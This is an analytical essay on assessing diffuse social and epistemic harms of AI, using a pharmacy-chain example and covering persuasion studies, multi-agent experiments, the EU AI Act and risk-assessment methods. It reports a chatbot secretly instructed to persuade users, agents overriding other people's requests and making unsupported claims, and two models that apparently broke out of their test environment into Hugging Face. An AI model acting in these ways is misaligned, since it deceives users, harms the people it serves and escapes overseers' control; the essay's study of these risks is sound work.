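A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays on self-driving cars, written by students in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and compared the students' own revisions with revisions by three models that had received the same expert feedback. They measured changes in meaning with software that represents each text as a point in space, placing similar texts close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in much the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model told to correct only the grammar added that the country would be ready once it could introduce them efficiently.

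This shows that the models pushed these particular essays towards similar conclusions, but people's opinions may not be converging, because a student can reject an edit or keep the original opinion after handing in the essay. The evidence on meaning is also inconsistent. In an analysis of 880,000 texts described in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Sourati and colleagues found that writing was becoming more uniform while its core content stayed the same.

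The more serious concern is that institutions may come to rely on similar judgements. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an estimate that models generated or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference in 2026. They found that these reviews gave less weight to a paper's clarity and significance and scored papers one point higher on average. One generous review does little harm, but if a fifth of the reviews share the same leanings, the conference may accept different research. An analyst can't identify the victims, since nobody knows which papers would otherwise have been accepted.

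### Persuasion at scale

Researchers often study AI persuasion by paying people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments of this kind, in which long conversations full of information were especially persuasive. People may rarely have such conversations when they aren't paid to.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally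 into the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. For a yes-or-no vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, they estimated a shift of 1 percentage point from the secret persuasion and 21 points from the open conversation.

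The effect was probably small mainly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secret persuader had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's app, but by the end 40% had still never seen a mention. If the whole effect occurred among the other 60%, it would average 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.06 standard deviations, in that group, which is still only a sixth of the effect of an open conversation.

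These results weaken the fear that a company could secretly change millions of minds, at least on a topic that people rarely discuss. They leave open whether a small shift would matter. Among 10 million voters, one percentage point is 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close referendum. But in the same electorate, the 95% confidence interval runs from 160,000 votes in the unintended direction to 370,000 in the intended one. The experiment also pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so it can't predict the result of a campaign for one side. It covered one issue for eight weeks, and the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

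A hazard analyst can identify the secret instructions as the source of the hazard, and random assignment lets the analyst trace their effect on the group, although not on any one voter. The company can remove the instructions. But if it wrote them deliberately, the company is both the source of the hazard and the party responsible for controlling it, so an analysis by its own safety team offers little protection.

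### When the agents belong to different people

Srinivasan and colleagues tested teams of AI agents that were building one program, so a single company could analyse the whole team. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people who need the same limited resource. They compared these agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings.

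One setting was a fully booked clinic. To book an urgent patient in time, an agent had to take a routine patient's slot, rebook that patient and notify them. The researchers counted a success only if the urgent patient was booked by the deadline and the displaced patient was rebooked. In half the scenarios, an urgent patient's agent received all the relevant facts in one call. In the other half, the facts arrived over two to five calls, some from other people, such as relatives. The table gives the success rates for teams whose agents could message one another.

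| Model | One call: coordinator | One call: team | Several calls: coordinator | Several calls: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

The team did worse in every comparison, but often no agent made an obvious mistake. When Opus 5 teams missed a deadline, the patient's agent had often booked a later day instead of moving someone else's appointment, as a polite human assistant might. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed when the facts were scattered, some agent had all the facts by the end, but no agent had made the booking.

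In another setting, agents shared a limited computing budget. As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. One agent waiting its turn does no harm, but if nearly all of them wait, the work doesn't get done.

Some agents did behave badly: when groups ordered food or booked trips, at least one agent overrode another person's request in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. The Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their runs. Claude Opus 5 produced that count by judging its own runs and Sonnet 5's, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. The results therefore show that a group can suffer harm when no agent is obviously at fault, but not that all of the harm arose this way.

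Paliskara and colleagues largely fixed the clinic's failures by giving every agent three instructions: insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, act on information from other callers, and make the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, this raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. A real clinic couldn't give these instructions to agents that patients had brought from several companies.

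It could, however, change its booking system. For the group orders, the researchers tested a rule that stopped an agent from completing an order until it had read its messages. When they repeated runs that had failed, 73% of the Opus 5 runs succeeded with the rule, compared with 46% without it. The owner of a shared resource can therefore act as the missing controller. This works for a clinic's calendar but not for a resource such as public trust in medical advice, which has no owner.

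The experiments used simulations designed to make people's requests conflict, so they don't show how often such failures happen in practice. The pharmacy chain could still plan for them. If customers' agents start reserving scarce medicines, each might sensibly reserve a spare packet, and together they could leave none for a patient who needs one that day. The chain could limit reservations without knowing how any of the agents work.

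### If customers stop asking pharmacists

Suppose customers used to ask the chain's pharmacists 400,000 questions a month. Two years after the assistant's launch, they ask 240,000. In one counter conversation in 1,000, a pharmacist notices a warning sign that the customer didn't mention, such as a persistent cough or weekly purchases of strong painkillers. Pharmacists now notice 240 warning signs a month instead of 400.

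The seven conditions give mixed results. The app has clear boundaries, but the loss occurs at the counter, outside the limits the safety team set. It is hard to call the source a defect, because a better assistant would draw more customers away. Customers with warning signs are exposed, but nobody knows who they are, and the harmful event is a conversation that never took place. The cause is uncertain, because customers may have moved to online shops or grown tired of queues.

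The assistant may also notice warning signs itself. If it recognises one in every 10,000 conversations, it gives 100 warnings a month, and customers get 60 fewer warnings than before. If it recognises one in every 5,000, it gives 200, and customers get 40 more than before. The team can't tell whether the change is harmful until it measures both how many warnings the change removes and how many the assistant adds.

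Other effects would be harder to count. Pharmacists who answer fewer questions may get less practice, although they are the safeguard when the assistant can't handle a conversation. They may also hear about fewer side effects and report fewer to the medicines regulator. Those reports can help improve the leaflets the assistant searches. Some customers may miss having a familiar person to ask.

The team should split the problem into parts. It can treat missed warning signs and pharmacists' loss of practice as ordinary hazards, with measurements and controls. For instance, the app could invite anyone who asks about the same painkiller three times in a month to talk to a pharmacist. The loss of a familiar person at the counter has no obvious severity rating. The chain also has a financial reason to overlook this loss, because fewer questions at the counter may let it employ fewer pharmacists.

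### Can the existing methods stretch?

A defender of STPA could point out that analysts using it can include any loss people care about. In their work on PHASE, Rismani and colleagues listed loss of creativity and loss of diversity for the image generator. The pharmacy chain could likewise add "customers lose contact with someone who might notice a problem" to its losses. The chain's STPA diagram would then show which team sets the pharmacists' hours and whether anyone tells that team about missed warnings.

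A control structure diagram works as long as it includes the people who can prevent the loss. Rismani and colleagues draw boundaries around activities that someone can control, such as making one storyboard. An artist can keep a storyboard distinctive, but the diversity of films depends on thousands of artists and several competing generators. In earlier interviews with Rismani and colleagues, practitioners similarly wondered how anyone could draw a control structure for ecological harm. A government agency with power over the whole industry could draw a wider diagram, so for some harms the problem is who does the analysis more than the method itself. But there may be no agency with enough authority to prevent the loss.

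BS 8611 lists societal hazards such as deception and loss of trust, so a team that uses it is less likely to forget them. But the checklist doesn't include a way to measure loss of trust, which was one of the problems Winfield and Winkle had when they rated the risks of their imaginary teddy bear. BSI's general test, that a robot should pose no more ethical risk than a person performing the same action, also doesn't account for scale. A pharmacist who slightly favours one brand of painkiller may influence 40 customers a day, and a colleague in the next town may favour another brand. An assistant with the same slight preference repeats it in every relevant conversation across the country, so the overall effect is much larger even though each recommendation passes the test.

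Public health offers the most promising comparison, because epidemiologists regularly study small effects on large populations. They estimate how many deaths air pollution causes without being able to name the people it killed. To do this, they measure how much pollution people breathe (the dose) and how the death rate changes with it (the response). If a share p of the population is exposed, and exposure multiplies the risk of an illness by r, the fraction of all cases due to the exposure is:

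p(r − 1) ÷ (1 + p(r − 1))

Suppose 40% of the pharmacy chain's customers have stopped talking to pharmacists, and that this makes a late diagnosis of serious illness 1.1 times as likely. The fraction of late diagnoses attributable to the change is 0.04 ÷ 1.04, or 3.8%. If the chain's customers receive 2,000 late diagnoses a year, about 77 of them result from the change. No doctor could identify the 77, but the chain could still decide whether preventing them is worth the cost. The method therefore does not require a particular event or a known victim.

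Researchers studying these harms need to measure people's exposure to AI, and minutes of use would be a poor measure if asking for answers does more harm than asking for hints. They also need to compare users with people who have not been exposed, who become harder to find as more people use AI. Even those who avoid it may read newspapers, leaflets and essays that models helped to write. The direction of cause can also be unclear. Li and colleagues note that using an assistant might make people more isolated, isolation might lead people to use an assistant, or both.

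The response can also vary between people. Li and colleagues cite a study in which social media use was associated with better well-being for some adolescents, worse well-being for others, and little difference for the rest. An average effect close to zero could hide a group that suffers considerable harm. Researchers can look for such a group, but if they examine enough groups, chance alone will make some appear harmed.

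Randomized experiments solve several of these problems for individuals, as the studies of skill and persuasion show. They work less well for harms that arise between people. An experiment that gives a chatbot to half the residents of a town can't measure the effect of the local newspaper closing, because both groups lose it. Researchers would have to compare whole towns, which takes more time and money.

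### Hard to measure or disputed

Some of these harms are hard to measure, while others are disputed. Almost everyone would agree that a late cancer diagnosis is bad, so the chain's problem with missed warning signs is a lack of evidence, which better data could largely fix. But people may disagree about whether it is bad that customers talk to pharmacists less, and data can't settle that. One customer may miss the contact, while another is glad not to discuss a rash in front of a queue.

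People could similarly disagree about which effects in these studies are harms. Abdulhai and colleagues treat the shift towards neutral essays as a distortion of what people meant, but a teacher might consider a more balanced essay an improvement. A supporter of basic income might welcome a chatbot that argues for it openly but object to one that does so secretly, because that is deceptive even if nobody changes their mind. Li and colleagues warn against treating every change in a user as harm, since people often seek advice in order to change what they think or do. They cite studies in which people felt less lonely just after using AI companions.

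Rismani and colleagues point out that neither FMEA nor STPA can answer the question "is this a good technology for society?" Their example is software that classifies people by gender. An analyst could use either method to find some of the software's errors and make it slightly safer, but this wouldn't address the objection that software shouldn't classify people's gender at all. An analyst could list "people lose the right to define their own gender" as a loss, but only after accepting the objection. Someone who rejected it would leave the loss out and could still follow every later step correctly.

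ISO's draft ties tolerable risk to the current values of society, so safety engineers might say that their work has always involved value judgements. With the robot arm, people agree that a broken wrist is bad for the technician, and they disagree mainly about how much risk of one is acceptable and how much a factory should spend to reduce it. But people disagree about whether a more uniform style of writing, a job replaced by software or a change in political opinion is harmful at all. A team has to decide whether to count such effects as harms before it can start its hazard list.

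## Other ways to assess social and epistemic harms

The pharmacy chain's hazard list includes some entries that its safety team can't assess with the usual procedure, such as the loss of a familiar person at the counter. Lawyers, regulators and researchers have proposed several other ways to assess such harms.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact and human-rights assessment | A description of the use; the views of people it affects | The rights at stake, how severe each effect is, and planned remedies | Usually the deployer |
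| EU systemic-risk duties | Tests of a model, or data about an online service | Risk reports, audits and changes to the model or service | Developers of the most capable models; the largest online services; the European Commission |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Test results and expert judgement | A severity and a likelihood for each route to harm | Mainly the developer |
| Intolerable-risk thresholds | Estimates of risk and judgements about what society should accept | A limit that people agree in advance | Regulators and developers |
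| Incident records | Reports of harmful events | Counts and recurring patterns | Anyone who builds, uses or regulates a similar system |
| Population monitoring | Surveys, usage data and health records, with a comparison group | An estimate of the effect on a whole population | A public body |

### Impact and human-rights assessment

In a human-rights impact assessment, a company starts with the people its product could affect and identifies which of their rights it could harm. It consults some of them, judges how severe each effect is, and plans how to prevent or remedy it. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) base severity on how grave the effect is, how many people it reaches, and whether anyone can put it right.

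None of these tests requires an injury, so they suit some of the harms that the Codex severity scale handled badly. Customers now ask the chain's pharmacists 160,000 fewer questions a month. The effect on most customers is slight, but many are affected. The chain could reverse part of the effect by putting more pharmacists at the counter, although a customer whose cancer went unnoticed can't get the lost months back. The chain would also have to ask customers, including those who prefer the app, how much they miss the contact.

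From December 2027, the AI Act will require a similar assessment from some organisations that use high-risk systems, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services. They will have to describe how they use the system, which groups it could harm and how, who supervises it, and how people can complain. This duty may not cover the medicines assistant, but the chain could still answer the same questions.

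Gasiola and colleagues argue that assessing risks to rights under the Act involves weighing the possible harm against the system's purpose, and the protection a rule gives against the burden it imposes. For example, the Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, even though the software may intrude just as much in those cases. Similarly, the chain could argue that help at 2 am justifies some loss of contact during the day. A customer who never needs help at night might weigh the two differently.

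Some epistemic harms correspond to a recognised right. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to receive information and the pluralism of the media, so an assessor could record the closure of a local newspaper as a harm to these. It is harder to say whose right is affected when students' essays become more alike. A company that assesses itself can also complete every step without changing anything, and there appears to be no controlled comparison showing that products with an impact assessment do less social harm than products without one.

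### The AI Act's duties for the most capable models

The chain can assess its own app but not the combined effect of a model that thousands of companies use. The AI Act gives part of that job to the model's developer. It has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs in this category. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce risks to society, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

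A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. A developer identifies the systemic risks, works out how each could lead to harm, tests the model, and compares the estimated risk with limits it set beforehand. It then reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Developers who follow the code must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

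Harmful manipulation is the closest of these to epistemic harm. It means strategically distorting what people believe or do, across large populations or among important decision-makers. A more effective version of the secretly persuasive chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested might qualify, but a gradual loss of variety in writing would not, because nobody is pursuing it as a strategy. Developers also have to look for other risks to society, but they have considerable freedom to decide which ones to examine further.

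The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must also address threats to fundamental rights (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

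The AI Office still depends heavily on what developers disclose. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face by themselves, outside their test environment. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) writes that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. National regulators will do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact would be, which they were due to do by August 2025. For some time, a model may therefore receive closer scrutiny than the products built on it.

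Nobody can yet tell whether these duties reduce harm to society. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, and developers send their full risk reports to the AI Office, where outside researchers can't readily check them.

### Civic discourse and the Digital Services Act

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, applies to online services rather than models. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, reduce those risks and undergo an independent audit. The risks include negative effects on civic discourse, elections and media pluralism.

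The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which made it subject to these duties. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, because this affects how many people see each publisher's work. OpenAI's formal risk assessment would then include the decline of shared information sources.

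The Commission has not settled how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess.

The law also lets outsiders check a company's claims. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks and the company's efforts to reduce them, and other researchers have a right to data that is already publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, is using the right to internal data to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, are drawing readers away from news sites. Google's records could show how often people click through to a newspaper with and without a summary, which is hard to measure from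 outside.

The largest platforms published their first risk assessments and audits in late 2024. In 2025, civil-society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, criticised the reports for concentrating on what users posted, paying less attention to the design of the services, and giving little data to show that the platforms' remedies worked. An auditor can confirm that a platform assessed its effect on civic discourse but has no agreed scale for checking the result.

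### Tracing pathways from a system to society

A legal duty to assess systemic risks still leaves a company needing a method. Probabilistic risk assessment, which aerospace engineers adopted during the Apollo programme, is one candidate. In nuclear power, engineers use it to estimate the probability of each sequence of events that could damage a reactor's core. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a version that follows a risk out of the AI system and into society. Their method has six main steps:

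1. The assessors choose one aspect to examine, such as a capability, an area of knowledge, a connection to the internet or a part of society that could suffer.
2. They imagine that aspect at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from what the system does well as well as from its mistakes.
3. They write out the pathway to the harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. At each stage they ask how the risk could spread or grow, for instance because many organisations adopt the same model.
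4. They rate the severity of the outcome from 1 to 6 and its likelihood from 0 to 8. The top likelihood level means odds between 1:1 and 1:10, and the bottom level means odds longer than one in a trillion.
5. They record their evidence, assumptions and doubts. If their estimates differ widely, they compare their reasons and then keep the highest estimate that remains.
6. A workbook converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9 and produces a report card. It also groups the risks under six headings, which include "social fabric erosion" and "governance breakdown".

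To estimate the likelihood of a whole pathway, the assessors combine the probabilities of its stages. For misuse, the simplest version is:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Suppose a medicines regulator uses this approach to examine one possible result of many pharmacies launching assistants. All the figures are invented.

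| Stage | Probability, if the previous stages happen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Customers ask pharmacists far fewer questions | 80% | Counts from shops |
| Pharmacists report far fewer side effects | 30% | Judgement |
| The regulator overlooks a dangerous combination of medicines for a year | 10% | Judgement |
| Someone dies who would otherwise have lived | 20% | Judgement |

The result is 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0048, or about 1 in 200. If each of the three judgements could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be from about 1 in 5,600 to 1 in 8. Better counts from the shops would barely narrow this range.

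The regulator's problem is typical. Wisakanto and colleagues describe structured expert judgement as the most common approach for stages that take place in society. Experts can draw on historical parallels, social science and indirect measurements, but they still have to judge how well these apply. The researchers acknowledge that these stages are the most subjective and that other assessors might not reproduce the results. Estimates of diffuse harms therefore rest mostly on judgement, even when the first stage is based on good data.

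They defend this by arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Writing out the pathway is useful in practice because it shows the regulator what to measure next. Side-effect reports are easy to count, so the regulator could replace the 30% with data within a year or two.

Two of the method's rules make its scores harder to compare. The first is to keep the highest estimate, which guards against complacency but also ranks the least understood harms higher, because their estimates vary most. The second is to use the highest risk level assigned to any scenario as the overall score on the report card, so writing more scenarios can raise the score but never lower it. The report card records how deep the assessment was, which helps readers allow for this.

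Specialists who reviewed the method particularly liked that it breaks complex scenarios into stages. Their feedback suggests that the method is usable, but it is not evidence that its estimates are accurate. The workbook was still an early version in initial user testing, and there are few past events against which to check forecasts of unprecedented harms.

### Limits set in advance

An estimate leads to action only if somebody has decided how much risk is too much. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) object in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that companies' frameworks concentrate on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Their definition of intolerable risk also covers severe inequality,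 economic loss and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", and it includes small harms that accumulate as well as single catastrophes.

A threshold can apply to the computing power used to train a model, to what the model can do, or to the estimated risk. Computing power is usually the first test of which models need closer attention, although it is only indirectly related to harm. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but the tests leave out how people will use the model. A risk threshold deals with harm directly but depends on the uncertain estimates that make probabilistic assessment difficult. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend using several kinds of threshold together.

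They also recommend a margin of safety. Suppose a regulator decides that medicines assistants must not increase late diagnoses of serious illness by more than 3%. A study estimates an increase of 2%, with a plausible range from 0% to 4%. Because the range extends above the limit, the regulator would ask for a larger study before treating the assistants as acceptable.

Comparing each new model with the one before can let risk build up. If each model is allowed to be 5% riskier than the last, ten releases can raise the risk by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) without any developer breaking the rule. Raman and colleagues call such comparisons a slippery slope, especially for models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer can't withdraw them later. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as what people can find with a search engine, avoids this buildup.

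Under one proposal, researchers and civil society assess how severe the harms to society are, regulators decide what level society will accept, and developers make sure their models stay below it. For harms that depend on how people use a model, such as misinformation, the proposal is to restrict some uses instead of stopping development altogether.

The proposal is based on published research, a roundtable and a workshop, and it has not been tested in practice. It also does not settle the political question of which changes in values count as harm. If the threshold is public, the regulator at least has to state its answer, so that people can object.

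### What incident records contain

Incident records describe cases that have already happened. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) searched two public databases for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and found 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. For each one, they recorded who was harmed, up to two kinds of harm, and every failure that contributed. The most common kind was harm to people's autonomy, such as impersonation with a fake voice or video. The table shows some of the failures, and an incident can appear in more than one row.

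| Contributing failure | Incidents | Share of the 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | 40% |
| Problematic collection or use of data | 86 | 17% |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI | 80 | 16% |
| False statements by the system | 56 | 11% |
| High demand for resources | 3 | 0.6% |

Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as those depicted in fake pornographic images. A company that studied only its own users would overlook these people.

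These shares describe what people report, which may differ greatly from the harm that occurs. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be sudden. Data centres use electricity and water continuously, which helps explain why resource demands appear in only three incidents. Fake videos of famous people attract journalists, while companies have little reason to publicise faults they find in their own tests. Li and colleagues acknowledge that gradual harms, such as a loss of critical thinking, are unlikely to appear at all. They also assumed the worst case when a report didn't establish whether anyone had been harmed, so the total includes unconfirmed harm.

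If the pharmacy chain's assistant caused one fatal overdose, the death would probably make the news and enter a database, but the 77 late diagnoses a year in the earlier example would not. A regulator that set its priorities by counting reports would investigate the overdose and never learn of the late diagnoses.

A gradual harm can enter incident records once it causes an event. For example, several magazines closed their online submission pages because so many people were sending them poor AI-written work. No single submission did much damage, and the closures made the problem visible only after it had become serious. Incident records can still help find hazards missing from the chain's list.

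### Monitoring a whole population

Detecting those 77 late diagnoses requires comparing large groups of people. Medicines regulators watch for side effects after they approve a drug, because some are too rare to show up in trials. A regulator could monitor medicines assistants in a similar way.

Suppose 30 pharmacy chains of the same size plan to launch assistants. The regulator randomly divides the towns they serve into two equal groups. The chains launch their assistants in the first group now and in the second two years later. As in the earlier example, the assistants increase late diagnoses by 4% where they are available.

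| | One chain | All 30 chains |
|---|---|---|
| Late diagnoses a year in towns with assistants | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Late diagnoses a year in towns without them | 962 | 28,846 |
| Difference | 38 | 1,154 |
| Typical variation in the difference by chance | 44 | 243 |

One chain couldn't distinguish the effect from chance, even with access to the diagnoses. Across all 30 chains, the difference is almost five times the typical chance variation. Real towns also differ in age, wealth and access to doctors, so the regulator would need many towns and several years of earlier records. The comparison would underestimate the effect if people in the second group of towns asked ChatGPT instead.

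The chains would object to waiting, and the regulator might need new legal powers to make them wait. The delay could also lead to deaths if the assistants notice more warning signs than pharmacists do. A random order is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether the assistants do better or worse than pharmacists.

Repeated surveys can measure effects that never appear in medical records. Each year the regulator could ask a new sample of people when they last spoke to a pharmacist. It could also ask them to judge a few statements about medicines, say how sure they are, and explain how they would check. If people become more confident without becoming more accurate, the regulator has found an epistemic harm before anyone is injured. It would need about 4,200 people in each survey to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 57% in the share who would check with a pharmacist. A survey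 alone wouldn't show why the share fell, so the regulator should also compare survey results between the two groups of towns.

Usage data help connect an effect with its cause. Suppose 12 of the chains use one developer's model and 18 use another's. If the same false belief about painkillers spreads among customers of the first 12 but not the other 18, the regulator has reason to question the first developer. A single chain would see only its own customers and might blame its own leaflets. The regulator would need every chain to count the same things in the same way, but it could often use totals without seeing the conversations themselves.

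Velez and colleagues used parts of this approach in their persuasion experiment, but nobody appears to have run a staged national release of AI assistants to measure their social effects.

### Adding these methods to a hazard analysis

The pharmacy chain's team can keep its list of hazards and add two columns, one for who can measure the harm and one for who can reduce it.

| Entry on the list | Who can measure it | Who can reduce it |
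|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrongly says that two medicines are safe together | The chain | The chain |
| The model reassures people too readily in every product that uses it | The developer, with reports from deployers | The developer |
| Fewer people with warning signs speak to a pharmacist | The regulator, with data from every chain | The chains, within a limit set by the regulator |
| A patients' forum closes because people ask chatbots instead | Researchers with data from search and chat services | Possibly the largest services |

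Responsibility for the second entry moves to the developer because only the developer can retrain the model. The chain still has to pass on what it finds and protect its own customers in the meantime. If it operates in the EU and considers the developer's technical documentation inadequate, it can complain to the AI Office, which 高 reports accepts such complaints from companies that build products on a model.

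For the third entry, the regulator measures the effect and sets the limit, and each chain chooses how to stay within it. If monitoring shows that assistants increase late diagnoses by 4%, a chain can use that figure instead of a guess in its risk estimate. It can then test a remedy, such as having the app invite some customers to talk to a pharmacist, and the regulator can check whether late diagnoses fall.

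Moving an entry to someone else's list is safe only if they accept it. Otherwise companies could easily treat a harm as someone else's problem, as AI agents did in tests by Srinivasan and colleagues. The chain should keep each entry open until the developer or regulator confirms in writing that they have accepted it. Perhaps nobody will ever accept the entry about the patients' forum. The chain's assistant has far fewer than the 45 million users that would bring it under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules, and each large service can say that the others contributed more to the forum's closure.
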